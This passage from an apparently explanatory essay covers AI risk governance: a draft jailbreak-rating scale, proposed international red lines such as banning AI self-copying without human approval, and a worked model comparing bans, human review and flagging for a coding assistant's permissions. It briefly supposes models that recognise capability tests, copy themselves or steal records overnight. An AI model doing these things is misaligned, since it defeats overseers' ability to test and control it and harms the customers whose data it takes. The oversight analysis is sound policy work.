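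A ban on one company's products also leaves alternatives available. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* points out that the US government's restriction on Anthropic's models ended just as a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. However, DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which might give governments a clearer trigger. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic hasn't said how the four scores would combine. Adding them could rank the same jailbreaks differently from taking the highest, as with the three hypothetical assistants.

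### Calls for shared red lines

If competition makes companies abandon their own limits, one answer is limits that apply to all of them. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. A 2024 statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing had already proposed some red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This would ban a capability when it is combined with a lack of human oversight.

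The decision model supports red lines for the very worst harms. When the loss is a million times the benefit and the other values stay the same, a ban is better than review if more than about one in 235,000 cases is harmful. It would take about 700,000 cases, none of them harmful, to be confident that the rate was below that. People also can't improve their judgement by trial and error if their first error is catastrophic.

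Critics reply that such lines are hard to word. Letting an agent start a second copy of itself to share work is an ordinary product feature, yet a strict reading of the Beijing statement might forbid it unless a person approved each copy. A narrower wording could cover only agents that move their own weights to outside computers, but it would miss an agent that bought access to the same model from a hosting company.

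Another objection is that nobody can verify compliance. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme. Governments also disagree about whether to have international limits. In September 2025, an American official told the United Nations that the United States rejected efforts at centralised global governance of AI. Supporters can answer that an imperfect agreement still makes violations easier to recognise and punish. But a shared limit will reassure a company about its rivals only if somebody can check what they are doing.

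Red lines about connections and permissions seem more practical than red lines about capability, at least for systems that an inspector can find, because they are easier to verify. An inspector can check whether anyone has connected an AI system to nuclear launch controls. Showing that a model cannot copy itself requires difficult tests, which a capable model might recognise as tests. Red lines about connections and permissions would still be very hard to enforce on private copies of open-weight models.

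Setting a red line can also lead people to treat everything short of it as safe. Ziosi and colleagues quote "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal safety engineers might set. A system could meet that goal and still kill someone when two minor failures coincided, so any list of red lines should include combinations.

### Combining the responses

The three responses can also work together, most simply when a flag triggers a review. Suppose the firm's software flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and reviewers look only at those. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the software flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. Reviewers wrongly approve about two of the nine, so roughly three harmful requests go ahead, including the one the software missed.

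With the earlier costs, and assuming nobody averts any of the loss from requests the software misses, this yields 0.70 per request. Reviewing everything yields 0.65 and flagging alone yields 0.49. The advantage disappears if the software catches fewer than about 83% of the harmful requests. Reviewers may also become careless, since 98% of the requests they see are harmless. The firm could mix in invented dangerous requests to measure how many its reviewers miss.

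Review protects people only if the assistant waits for the reviewer's answer and treats no reply as a refusal. If the assistant can proceed without approval, review is no different from flagging.

The firm can also flag what its reviewers have approved. If staff who watch the approved systems can avert half the loss from missed harms, a ban becomes better than review at about one harmful case in 120, rather than one in 240. Some combinations that would otherwise be too dangerous to approve then become acceptable.

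A ban with exceptions makes sense when the average case is too dangerous but the firm can identify a safer group. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful overall, so a ban is best, but only one in 10,000 is harmful among teams that use only invented customer data. Reviewing those teams' requests yields 0.83 per request, compared with zero under a complete ban. The exception should depend on something the firm can check, such as which database the key opens. A condition like "low risk" would bring back the problems of an ordinary review.

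For the coding assistant, the result could look like this:

| Combination | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access without customer data | Flag | The firm can undo most of the likely damage |
| Database key, with a programmer present and no internet access | Review | The danger depends on what the key opens and whether backups exist |
| Database key, internet access and overnight work | Ban, except with invented data | Nobody can recover stolen records, and nobody is there to stop the theft |

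The firm also needs to decide who can change this table. It could let any security engineer tighten a response immediately, but require approval from two senior people and a week's wait to loosen one. This applies separation of duty to the rules, and gives a manager with a deadline that week less reason to request a looser response. Every exception should have an expiry date and a written explanation. If the firm has granted 40 of the last 50 exceptions requested, either the ban is too broad or the people reviewing requests are approving them too readily, and the written explanations should help show which.
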